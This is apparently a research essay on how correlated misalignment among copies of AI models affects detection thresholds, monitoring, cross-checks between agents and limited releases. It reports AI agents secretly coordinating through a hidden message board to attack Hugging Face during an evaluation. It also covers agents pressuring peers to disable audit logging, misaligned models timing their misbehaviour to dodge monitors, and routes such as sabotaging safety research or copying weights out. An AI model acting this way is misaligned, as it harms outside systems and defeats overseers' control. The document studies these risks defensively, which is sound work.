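Real organisations will often be somewhere between the two extremes. An organisation might run several models, or models from separate training runs that share data and methods. A *correlation coefficient* $\rho$ measures how strongly the alignment of one agent goes with that of another. It is 0 for independent agents and 1 for copies. If each of $N$ agents has a probability $p$ of being misaligned and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of the number of misaligned agents is

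$$Np(1-p)\left[1+(N-1)\rho\right]$$

*Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* (Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, 2008) gives this formula for models also used to study loan defaults and computer storage failures. The part before the brackets is the variance for independent agents. The part in brackets is the factor by which correlation increases that variance, and $\rho$ has a large effect because it is multiplied by $N-1$.

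| Correlation | Variance compared with independent agents | Standard deviation of the number misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 5.8 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 18 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 56 |

With 1,000 agents, a correlation of only 0.001 between them doubles the variance. A correlation that small is undetectable by comparing a few pairs of agents, so a developer cannot treat its agents as independent just because no correlation showed up in a small test.

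When the developer finds one misaligned agent, a correlation of $\rho$ raises the chance that another agent is misaligned from $p$ to $p + (1-p)\rho$. At a correlation of 0.1, the chance rises from 0.31% to about 10%, twice the developer's prior before any testing, so the developer should stop the other agents and test them again. If the agents are copies of one model, the chance rises to 100% and no further test is necessary.

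If harm grows with the square of the number of misaligned agents, the formula gives the expected harm exactly, and that harm is proportional to the variance plus the square of the mean. Expected harm is about 25 times as high at a correlation of 0.1 as with independent agents, and about 240 times as high with copies.

When a catastrophe needs a minimum number of agents, the correlation coefficient is not enough to estimate the risk, because very different organisations can have the same coefficient. Each row of the next table describes 1,000 agents that each have a 0.31% chance of being misaligned, with a correlation of about 0.1 between agents.

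| Source of the correlation | Chance of at least 1 misaligned agent | Chance of at least 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent models, each running 100 copies | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| A shared misalignment rate that varies smoothly (the beta-binomial distribution) | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| A one in ten chance that all agents share one alignment, and otherwise independence | 86% | 0.03% |

The chance of at least 100 misaligned agents varies a hundredfold between the rows. Anyone who reports a correlation between models should therefore also report how often many of them fail together.

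The first row matters for the common recommendation, made by Hammond and colleagues, to diversify the models behind AI agents as protection against correlated failures. If 100 misaligned agents are enough for a catastrophe, replacing one model with ten makes the catastrophe about ten times as likely, since any of the ten could cause it alone. If the catastrophe needs 200 agents, two models have to be misaligned at once, and the chance falls from 0.31% to about 0.04%. Diversifying helps only if no single model runs enough copies to cause the catastrophe alone. A developer could meet that condition by limiting each model's share of the workforce.

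### How copying changes the threshold

The best threshold depends on the cost ratio, so the number of copies matters only if it changes the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm by different factors. If the cost of a miss grows by a factor $a$ and the cost of a false alarm by a factor $b$, the formula for the best threshold gives

$$\text{new threshold} = \text{old threshold} - \frac{\ln(a/b)}{d}$$

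where $d$ is the distance between the average scores of aligned and misaligned models. The table starts from a cost ratio of 100 with the original detector and shows what happens if the developer plans to run ten times as many copies.

| Effect of ten times as many copies | Cost ratio | Best threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both costs grow tenfold | 100 | 0.17 | 43% | 3.4% |
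| A miss costs ten times as much, a false alarm the same | 1,000 | −0.98 | 84% | 0.14% |
| A miss costs 100 times as much, a false alarm ten times | 1,000 | −0.98 | 84% | 0.14% |
| A miss costs 100 times as much, a false alarm the same | 10,000 | −2.13 | 98% | 0.002% |
| A miss costs ten times as much, a false alarm 100 times | 10 | 1.32 | 9% | 25% |
| A miss costs the same, a false alarm ten times as much | 10 | 1.32 | 9% | 25% |

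In the first row, ten times as many copies of a misaligned model do ten times the damage, and rejecting an aligned model wastes ten times as much useful work. Both losses grow by the same factor, so the threshold stays the same.

But part of the cost of a false alarm does not grow with the number of copies, because one new training run replaces all of them. At a threshold of 0.17, filling 1,000 posts takes about 1,850 training runs with separately trained agents, but fewer than two on average with copies. At a threshold of −0.98, it takes about 6,400 runs with separately trained agents and 6.4 with copies. With 1,000 copies, lowering the threshold from 1 to −0.98 is therefore worthwhile if the stakes per copy are more than about 0.55 times the cost of a training run, compared with 550 times for a single agent.

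The work lost while a replacement is in training grows with the number of copies, which limits this effect. Suppose the harm from one misaligned copy is 100 times the loss from leaving one copy's work undone during the delay, and a training run costs 1,000 times that loss. The cost ratio is then about 1 for ten copies, 50 for 1,000 and 99 for 100,000, and the best threshold falls from 2.48 to 0.52 to 0.17. Adding more copies hardly changes the threshold after that, because the training run is already a small part of the total cost.

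Harm that grows faster than the number of copies lowers the threshold further. Nagaraj and Lee expect risk to grow this way once there are more agents than human reviewers can oversee and the systems that different agents can damage begin to overlap. At a cost ratio of 10,000, the best threshold for the original detector rejects 98% of aligned models, which leaves almost nothing to deploy. A developer should then find a better detector or run fewer copies. If harm grows with the square of the number of copies and the cost of a false alarm grows in proportion to that number, running a tenth as many copies would cut the ratio from 10,000 to 1,000.

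The last two rows of the table support the opposite conclusion. The harm from a false alarm can grow faster than the number of copies if a flag stops a whole workforce at once. A hospital that loses one of 1,000 separately trained agents can give its work to the others, but if all 1,000 are copies of a flagged model, no agents are left to take over. This matters most when the developer flags a model already in service, because before release customers still have whatever they were using. A developer can reduce the harm by keeping an older model ready as a replacement, which would let it use a stricter threshold.

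The threshold should also be more lenient if one misaligned copy is enough to do all the damage, because extra copies then add to the benefit of an aligned model without adding to the harm from a misaligned one. Developers should be cautious about relying on this argument, because it applies only if a single copy would almost certainly cause the catastrophe. Otherwise, more copies usually mean more chances for it to happen.

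The detection threshold should reflect the total number of copies across all customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that when one model powers applications in many sectors, a fault in it can affect all of them at once. A company that rents 50 copies may reasonably judge that a miss would do it limited damage. The developer has to add up the damage across every company, including harm that grows faster than the number of copies and that no individual customer would notice. So a threshold that suits each customer separately can be too lenient for the model as a whole.

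### What many copies reveal about one model

Running many copies produces a lot of evidence about a single model. A test on 1,000 tasks will usually miss a model that misbehaves on one task in 10,000. But if 1,000 copies each do 100 tasks a day, the model will misbehave about ten times a day. A separately trained agent with the same flaw and workload would misbehave about once every 100 days. One confirmed case is also enough to justify withdrawing every copy, whereas if the agents had been trained separately, a case in one would be little evidence about the other 999.

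This advantage is largest for harm that builds up slowly. Nagaraj and Lee show that monitoring during deployment cannot reduce the risk from an instant, irreversible action, because a monitor detects the action only once it is complete. Their proof assumes that monitoring does not affect how often such actions occur. A compulsory delay before the action takes effect would give the monitor time to intervene, and a developer could build in this delay before release.

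More observations reduce only the errors that vary from one observation to the next. Copies have the same weights, so running a probe on a second copy's activations for the same prompt adds almost no information. If an aligned model has a harmless habit that sets off the probe, every copy has it. The probe will likewise miss deception in every copy if a misaligned model represents it in a way the probe cannot read.

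Nagaraj and Lee give a formula for averaging several monitors whose errors are partly shared, and it applies equally to repeated tests of one model. If each test's error has a variance of 1 and the errors of any two tests have a correlation $w$, the variance of the average of $n$ tests is

$$w + \frac{1-w}{n}$$

More tests shrink only the second term. With the original detector, four tests with independent errors would halve the standard deviation, which is as good as doubling the distance between aligned and misaligned models from 2 to 4. At a cost ratio of 100, the expected cost per candidate would fall from 0.58 to 0.09. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, four tests would reduce the expected cost only to 0.39, and no number of tests could bring it below 0.31.

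A detector may be unable to detect some misaligned models at all. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a coding agent whose monitors all count destructive operations but never check their targets. The agent could switch from deleting scratch files to deleting the main version of a program without changing the count. Adding more monitors of the same kind would not help, but adding one that checks the targets would.

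Even a small blind spot limits how much confidence repeated tests can provide. Suppose 1% of misaligned models look exactly like aligned ones to the detector. If the prior probability of misalignment is 5%, the odds that a model is aligned cannot exceed 1,900 to 1, no matter how many tests it passes. If a miss is more than 1,900 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should not deploy any model based on this detector alone. Treating 100 clean results as independent would hide this limit.

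Retraining the detector on the same labelled examples is unlikely to remove such a blind spot. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which several firms reject the same people because the firms rely on the same model. It finds that when the shared errors come from the data, rerunning the same learning algorithm on the same sample helps little, and reducing the errors requires more data. For a misalignment detector, the most useful new data would be examples of misalignment unlike those already in the training set.

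### Why copies are poor checks on one another

Organisations often protect themselves by having one worker check another. Suppose a dangerous action needs the approval of two agents. If the agents were trained separately, the chance that both are misaligned is about one in 100,000. If they are copies, it is about one in 320, the same as for a single agent, because if one is misaligned, so is the other. Requiring a second copy's approval therefore provides no protection against misalignment unless the copies have conflicting aims.

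Agreement among copies is misleading for the same reason. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can all fail on the same input, and that their consensus then makes a wrong answer look reliable. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when the same model writes a program, defends it and tests it for weaknesses, its failures at the three stages tend to coincide, so some defects escape all three. A manager should therefore give a plan's approval by 20 copies little more weight than its approval by one.

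Checks by copies still have some value, because a copy that starts fresh can catch another copy's random mistake or notice that a malicious web page has misled the other copy. The LessWrong post *redundant ai alignment* models mathematically whether many copies of a partly aligned AI could keep each other in check. It concludes that this would probably help at first but become less effective over time, and that under some assumptions it could make matters worse.

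Recent incidents give some reason to doubt that copies will report one another. Anderson describes how OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, using file names to set up a hidden message board. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing the same. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack. But agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may not have been typical. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these evaluations and used models that refused fewer hacking requests.

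Copies share their weights but receive different inputs, so a model whose misalignment depends on context can behave well in some settings and badly in others, even at the same moment in different copies. This complicates the all-or-none picture. Anderson's concern is that many copies may also share a context, such as a company's code repository, and that something in it could make them all misbehave at once. An organisation that had looked like 1,000 independent workers for months could then suddenly behave like a single misaligned agent.

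Anderson concludes that a monitor should always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from a different family. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains more generally that several layers of protection are no better than one if they all fail in the same circumstances. A different model is clearly better than a copy, but a developer should not treat the monitor and the agents as independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models make correlated errors too.

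## How far the failures of copies coincide in practice

The comparison of 1,000 copies with 1,000 separate agents relied on the assumption that if one copy is misaligned, all of them are. This holds for their weights, which are identical. But copies get different tasks, prompts and memories, so they may not all misbehave at the same time, and a catastrophe that needs many agents depends on how many do.

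### Coherent and context-dependent misalignment

The number of copies that misbehave together depends on whether the misalignment is coherent (present in most situations) or context-dependent (triggered only by certain inputs). Anthropic treats these as two ends of a spectrum and suggests measuring coherence roughly as the share of possible inputs that trigger misaligned computation.

This share also determines how strongly the misbehaviour of different copies is correlated. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of being misaligned, and a misaligned model misbehaves in a share $c$ of contexts. If two copies work in unrelated contexts, the correlation between their misbehaviour is

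$$\rho = \frac{c(1-p)}{1-pc}$$

which is almost equal to $c$ when $p$ is small. The table uses the 0.31% chance of misalignment from the earlier comparison. The last two columns show what happens if the model is in fact misaligned.

| Share of contexts that trigger misbehaviour | Correlation between copies | Average number misbehaving, out of 1,000 | Chance that 1,000 random test contexts include a trigger |
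|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 100 | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 10% |

Coherent misalignment is more dangerous partly because more copies misbehave at once. Anthropic adds that a coherently misaligned model is more likely to act on its best opportunities, and that one copy can take a small step that helps another copy later. Coherent misalignment is also easier to detect because a test is more likely to include a trigger, but the model may still escape detection. Training will have penalised the model whenever it misbehaved openly, so a model that is still coherently misaligned after training is more likely to be careful. Misbehaviour that never came up in training, however, may be quite blatant when it appears.

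The low correlations in the table depend on the copies working in unrelated contexts. In Anderson's example of copies that share a code repository, if 1% of repositories trigger misbehaviour, either all the copies misbehave or none do. The chance that they all misbehave is 1% for any one repository, but the chance that this happens at least once reaches 95% after 300 repositories. An attacker could also plant the trigger deliberately. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a shared model is an attractive target if the attacker gains more from each additional copy without needing more resources for the attack.

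A careful misaligned model might want only one copy to act, since repeated attempts are easier to notice, but this is hard to arrange without communication. Anthropic calculated that if each copy acts independently, with the probability that makes exactly one attempt most likely, the chance of exactly one attempt is still only about 37% for a large number of copies. Anthropic also tested whether its models could take a harmless action at a chosen low rate. Some could when the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness, such as a random ID, but in more realistic settings they never took the action. This is some evidence that copies cannot easily avoid making the same choice, although a model could have underperformed on purpose.

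### Shared causes and contagion

Copies can misbehave together because the same trigger affected them all, or because one copy's misbehaviour spread to the others, and the two causes need different remedies. Nagaraj and Lee show that dividing agents into isolated groups limits contagion but does not fix a fault in the model they all share. They also warn that cutting technical connections may not stop contagion if agents can still persuade one another. If agents defer to their peers more under stress, this can make them fail together even without an outside shock.

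The attack on Hugging Face involved both a shared cause and contagion. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation. About 1,200 used the hidden message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

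Most of the agents launched therefore took no part. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, so its counts are approximate.

The shared cause was a set of tasks that the agents could not solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other.

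The misbehaviour then spread through messages. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part, so copies in similar situations did not all behave alike.

The surrounding set-up also mattered. In an evaluation built after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the system prompt and software used in ChatGPT. A developer that measures how often one copy misbehaves in one set-up therefore cannot assume the same rate in another.

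In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, Chidichimo (2026) studied contagion under more controlled conditions. Agents exchanged maintenance and test reports before configuring a software release, and a rule required them to keep audit logging on. They turned logging off in 40% of decisions when they had incentives to do so, compared with 13% under neutral conditions.

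Chidichimo removed or restored messages and measured how the agent's preference for turning logging off changed, to find out which messages had contributed. Another agent's message was part of the explanation for 74% of the 485 violations analysed. The share rose to 95% when Chidichimo also traced what had prompted the deciding agent's own earlier replies, although Chidichimo did not test whether those earlier messages had changed the final decision.

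In 61% of the violations, any one of several messages would have been enough to cause the violation. In these cases, removing only the most important message left 93% of decisions in violation. Across all 485 cases, removing the whole group of supporting messages cut violations from 98% to 9%. A filter that catches most harmful messages may therefore prevent few violations when many copies send similar ones. But contagion did not occur in every task. In another task, where agents were allowed to approve requests only after an independent identity check, they broke the rule in none of 1,800 decisions.

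In April 2026 Anthropic argued that misalignment was unlikely to spread far among copies of its models unnoticed. The copies would have to communicate through text that monitors or employees could read, and somebody would probably notice a harmful plan that reached hundreds of copies over a few days. At OpenAI, agents rebuilt the message board on July 8, and no alert led to an investigation until July 19, even though an internal team had seen an earlier board in May. OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach if they had been running. Anthropic's argument assumed working safeguards, so the incident does not refute it. But Anthropic's main monitoring system did not cover most evaluations at the time either.

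### How often different models make the same mistakes

A developer could try to avoid these problems by running several different models. How much this helps depends on how independently they fail, and most of the evidence on that comes from ordinary mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. On a second set, answered by 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. In the second set, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after allowing for company and architecture.

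Raw agreement can be misleading because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure of the form

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

The expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy, so a value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. The measure uses the probabilities the models give to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its band. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and its cause is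 still unclear.

A more recent test suggests that models' errors still tend to coincide. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

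Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked at actions instead of answers. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied recent price trends, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. For each model, they estimated how strongly its trades responded to the price gap and subtracted that response from the trades. They then correlated the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

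The correlation was higher for more capable pairs, and capability explained about half the variation between pairs. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues report that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company.

This is weak evidence that the company does not matter, since only about three of the 21 pairs could have come from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a much larger comparison, did find a modest company effect. The correlated part of the trades also may not have been a mistake, since two models that both respond sensibly to a price trend would look correlated by this method.

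Ross and colleagues then simulated a market to see when such similarity does harm. In each run, copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the copies had accurate information, replacing random traders with them kept the price closer to the asset's true value. But when every copy read the same eight comments falsely claiming that the asset was overvalued, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market with only random traders. The comments misled all three models tested, so mixing the models would probably not have helped much, though Ross and colleagues did not test this.

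### What running several models achieves

Ross and colleagues' mathematical model shows why diversity has limits. It divides the part of an agent's behaviour unrelated to the price gap into a component shared by copies of the same model, with variance $A$, a component shared by every agent in the same environment, with variance $E$, and an individual component. If a large number of agents are split equally among $K$ models, the variance of their average is

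$$E + \frac{A}{K}$$

Adding models reduces only the second term. To reduce the first, the organisation has to give agents different information or keep them apart.

In the trading scenarios, a single model's variance was 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not bring the variance below 0.010. This implies an average correlation of about 0.48 between models. Averaging eight models would reduce the variance by about 46%, compared with 88% if the models were independent.

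*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found a similar pattern in a hiring simulation. Twenty firms each used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If all the firms used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview, and if their rankings were independent, only 0.3% would. When the models were chosen at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview, so using different models helped but left the rankings far from independent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared errors may not account for the whole 20%.

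The difference between partial and full independence is especially large when one agent checks another. Suppose again that a dangerous action needs approval from two agents, each with a 0.31% chance of being misaligned.

| Correlation between the two agents' alignment | Chance that both are misaligned |
|---|---|
| 1 (two copies) | 1 in 320 |
| 0.48 (the trading figure, for illustration) | 1 in 670 |
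| 0.1 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 100,000 |

At a correlation of 0.48, adding a second model from another company only halves the risk. Even at 0.1, the risk is more than 30 times what it would be if the models were independent. A developer that multiplies the two probabilities could therefore greatly overstate the protection.

A monitor that resembles the model it watches may also rate that model's answers too highly. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

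Choosing a monitor from a different company or with a different design therefore helps, but does not ensure that its errors are independent. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) studied systems that call in a human when two agents disagree, and found that disagreement becomes a less reliable warning as the agents' errors become more correlated. Replacing one agent with a different kind of classifier did not solve the problem when the replacement failed on the same cases. The study recommends measuring how often a pair of agents disagrees usefully before relying on them, which is better than judging their independence by who made them.

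### Correlated mistakes and correlated misalignment

None of these correlations between different models measures misalignment. Two models can choose the same wrong answer about Colombian law because it is tempting, even if they share no goals. Companies also train their models' goals and conduct differently, so misalignment could be less correlated than mistakes.

Failures could also be more correlated across companies' models. Developers train on much of the same text, and Anthropic believes that blackmail by Claude models originated in pretraining. If it came from widely used text, other companies' models could have learned it too. Companies also use similar methods to train models on difficult tasks, and those methods can reward cheating. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

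There is very little direct evidence. Copies of two different OpenAI models took part in the attack, which suggests that they shared some tendencies, but they came from the same company and used the same message board. METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised unauthorised message boards. This suggests that similar misbehaviour can arise separately, but a few incidents are not enough to estimate a correlation.

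Researchers could estimate how strongly context-dependent misalignment is correlated across models by running models from many companies through the same audit scenarios and checking whether they misbehave in the same scenarios. Coherent misalignment would be much harder to study this way, because researchers lack confirmed examples of models that became coherently misaligned by accident. Until there is better evidence, a developer that relies on a second model as a safeguard should check whether its plans would still be acceptable if the two models' alignment were strongly correlated.

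## Second tests, postponed verdicts and how developers decide

Besides running a second model, a developer can add a check by running a second test on the same model, postponing the verdict until there is more evidence, or releasing the model to a few users first.

### Two ways to combine two tests

Suppose a developer has two tests as good as the original detector from the worked example, each with a threshold of 1. Each test misses 16% of misaligned models and flags 16% of aligned ones. The developer can reject a model if either test flags it (an *either-flag* rule) or only if both do (a *both-flags* rule).

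If the tests err independently, the either-flag rule misses only the 2.5% of misaligned models that pass both tests. But aligned models have two chances to set off a false alarm, and 29% do. The both-flags rule reverses these rates, missing 29% of misaligned models and falsely flagging 2.5% of aligned ones.

Real tests usually share some errors. Suppose that in a share $\rho$ of cases the second test just repeats the first test's result, and that otherwise the two are independent. If each test has a miss rate of $m$, the chance that both miss a misaligned model is

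$$\rho m + (1-\rho)m^2$$

The table gives the miss rate followed by the false alarm rate.

| Rule | Independent errors | Half the results repeated | All results repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 16%, 16% | 16%, 16% | 16%, 16% |
| Reject on either flag | 2.5%, 29% | 9.2%, 23% | 16%, 16% |
| Reject only on both flags | 29%, 2.5% | 23%, 9.2% | 16%, 16% |

Given a 5% prior probability of misalignment, a model that passes one test has a 1.0% chance of being misaligned. Passing a second, independent test lowers this to 0.19%, but if the second test just copies the first test's result half the time, the chance falls only to 0.62%.

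Anthropic uses something like a both-flags rule to monitor its own staff's use of Claude. When it assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the main first-stage monitor flagged about 1% of the traffic it read, and a second stage filtered out 95% of those flags before researchers saw the rest. Anthropic planted five transcripts of simulated attacks in a day's traffic, and the second stage let four through to researchers, but it filtered out two real incidents in which the model had inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. A both-flags rule makes sense for traffic that nobody could read in full, but it is a poor choice for release decisions, where a miss is catastrophic.

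Both rules also discard information by reducing each score to a yes or no. If the errors are independent, the developer can instead multiply the two likelihood ratios, which for these detectors amounts to adding the scores. At a miss rate of 2.5%, adding the scores gives a false alarm rate of 19%, compared with 29% for the either-flag rule and 48% for a single test.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

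In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1984) studied the same choice in organisations that approve projects. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, which corresponds to the either-flag rule. In a *polyarchy*, any one of several people can approve a project, so it is rejected only if they all reject it, as under the both-flags rule. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones.

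They concluded that the conditions under which polyarchies do better seem more plausible, even when everyone sets their own standard for approval rationally. For AI models, which structure is better depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The two structures treat a model differently only if it passes one test and fails the other. With two equally good tests at a threshold of 1, these results cancel out, so the model is still 5% likely to be misaligned. Deploying it is right only if a miss is less than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That condition is plausible for an ordinary business project, which can lose only a limited sum, but not for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

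The choice between a hierarchy and a polyarchy matters less if the developer adjusts the thresholds to suit it. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the best single threshold on one test gives an expected loss of 0.58 per candidate. A hierarchy of two independent tests reduces this to 0.40, with both thresholds at 1. A polyarchy reduces it to 0.45 if the developer lowers both thresholds to about −0.1, but raises it to 1.48 if they stay at 1. Adding the two tests' scores reduces it to 0.31.

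A polyarchy can therefore be dangerous when it arises by accident. Suppose a product team whose model fails one safety review can take it to another, and a pass from either is enough. If each reviewer set its threshold as if it had the final say, the miss rate rises from 16% to 29%. A developer can prevent this by deciding in advance that a later pass does not cancel an earlier flag unless someone has explained the flag.

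Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, added committees, which approve a project if enough members agree, and weighed the gains from more evaluation against its cost. With three independent tests and a rule that rejects a model if at least two flag it, the expected loss in the example falls to about 0.27. Compared with a two-test hierarchy, the third test is worth buying if it costs less than about 13% of the loss from a false alarm.

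### Leaving some models undecided

A developer can save money by giving the second test only to models whose first score is ambiguous. This requires two thresholds. The developer deploys models that score below the lower one, rejects those above the upper one, and gives the rest the second test.

Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, use this approach to cap both error rates at once. With the original detector, no single threshold can keep both misses and false alarms below 10%, because the lowest rate it can achieve for both is 16%. Rava and Gang meet both caps by leaving some cases undecided and measuring errors only among the rest. The capped miss rate becomes

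$$\frac{\text{misaligned models deployed}}{\text{misaligned models deployed or rejected}}$$

and they define the false alarm rate in the same way for aligned models. They prove that the rule with the fewest undecided cases uses two cut-offs on the likelihood ratio.

One of their simulations uses two bell curves as far apart as those in the worked example. With both error rates capped at 10%, even someone who knew the curves exactly would leave 19.4% of cases undecided. The table adds two stricter pairs of caps, calculated the same way.

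| Cap on misses | Cap on false alarms | Deploy below | Reject above | Aligned models undecided | Misaligned models undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.60 | 1.40 | 19% | 19% |
| 1% | 10% | −0.53 | 1.84 | 67% | 43% |
| 1% | 1% | −0.90 | 2.90 | 81% | 81% |

In practice, a developer has to choose the thresholds from labelled examples. Rava and Gang's method tries every pair of thresholds on a calibration set. For each pair, it computes one evidence score for aligned examples and another for misaligned ones. Each score rises with each correct decision and falls with each error. A pair passes if both scores are high enough, and the method then combines the passing pairs into one rule that decides as many cases as possible. Both error rates among decided cases are then below their caps with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, however poor the detector is.

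This guarantee leaves more cases undecided. With 500 calibration examples of each kind and 10% caps, the method left an average of 42.2% of cases undecided when the curves were 2 apart and 1.7% when they were 3 apart. An earlier method that set the observed error rates equal to the caps left fewer cases undecided, but it exceeded at least one cap in 49.5% to 77.3% of trials.

The guarantee still holds if misaligned models become more or less common, but it fails if real misaligned models score differently from the examples. Any cap that a developer calibrates on model organisms has the same weakness.

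The 10% miss rate also excludes the undecided models. In the first row of the table, aligned and misaligned models are equally likely to be undecided, so an undecided model has the same 5% chance of being misaligned as before the test. Out of 50 misaligned models, the developer would deploy about 4 and leave about 10 undecided. If it tossed a coin for each undecided model, it would miss 18% of misaligned models overall, compared with 16% using a single threshold. A developer that announces a 10% miss rate among decided cases should therefore also publish the share of models it left undecided and what it did with them.

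### When a second test is worth its price

The costs of the two errors determine which models to investigate. Suppose a second pass/fail test has a miss rate of $m$ and a false alarm rate of $f$, and costs $c$ times as much as a false alarm. For a model with probability $p$ of being misaligned, following the second test's result has an expected cost of

$$c + p\,r\,m + (1-p)f$$

where $r$ is the cost ratio. Deploying the model at once costs $pr$ on average, and rejecting it at once costs $1-p$. The developer should choose the lowest of the three.

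Suppose a second test is right 84% of the time, errs independently of the first, and costs 5% as much as a false alarm. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the second test is worth running on models with between a 0.25% and a 4.7% chance of being misaligned. With the original detector and a prior of 5%, these models score between −0.53 and 0.97 and make up about half of all candidates. The expected cost per candidate, including the extra tests, falls from 0.58 to 0.41 times the cost of a false alarm. Giving every model both tests and rejecting any that either test flags would raise it to 0.45.

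A second test is most valuable when deploying and rejecting are equally good. At that point, the most the developer should pay for it, as a fraction of the loss from a false alarm, is

$$\frac{r}{1+r}\,(1-m-f)$$

This is about 0.68 for the test above. If the second test also gives a score, and its errors correlate at 0.5 with the first test's, it is worth at most about 0.43. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 0.18. Running a similar probe again is therefore worth little, but a slower, more expensive test that fails in different ways may be worth more than it costs.

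### Limited release

A developer can also postpone the verdict by releasing a model to a few users or for a few purposes. This reduces the harm a misaligned model can do while the developer gathers evidence, but gives up some of the benefit if the model is aligned.

Suppose a limited release keeps half the benefit of a full one but carries 5% of the expected harm. At a cost ratio of 100, a limited release is the best choice for a model with between a 0.5% and a 9% chance of being misaligned. These models score between −0.15 and 1.32 on the original detector. The developer would then reject 9% of aligned models outright instead of 43%, and the expected cost would fall from 0.58 to 0.45, even if nobody learned anything from the release.

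A limited release helps only if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. If it halved both, it would never be better than both a full release and a rejection. A developer that overestimates the protection can make things worse by adding a limited release. In the example, 23% of misaligned models would go into limited release. If this carried half the expected harm of a full release instead of 5%, the expected cost would be 0.97, well above the cost of having no limited release.

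A limited release can also provide valuable evidence. If a model has a 1% chance of being misaligned and a misaligned one has an 80% chance of revealing itself during the trial, a model that completes the trial without incident has about a 0.2% chance of being misaligned. But a careful misaligned model might wait for the full release to misbehave, and an ordinary fault might appear only in situations that the trial users never create. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to see the arrival of artificial general intelligence as a single discontinuous moment, and now sees it as one point among many. If that is right, developers can learn from each release before the next, as long as mistakes remain recoverable.

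In a recent example of limited release, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. It did so largely because the model's hacking skills would also help attackers; misalignment was not the main reason. Anthropic also urged those partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do harm that was hard to reverse.

The restriction also reduced the risk from misalignment enough for Anthropic to leave external use out of its risk assessment. But all six routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered depended on its own staff using the model. A limited release does little to block these routes, which included the model sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code, and copying its weights to an outside server.

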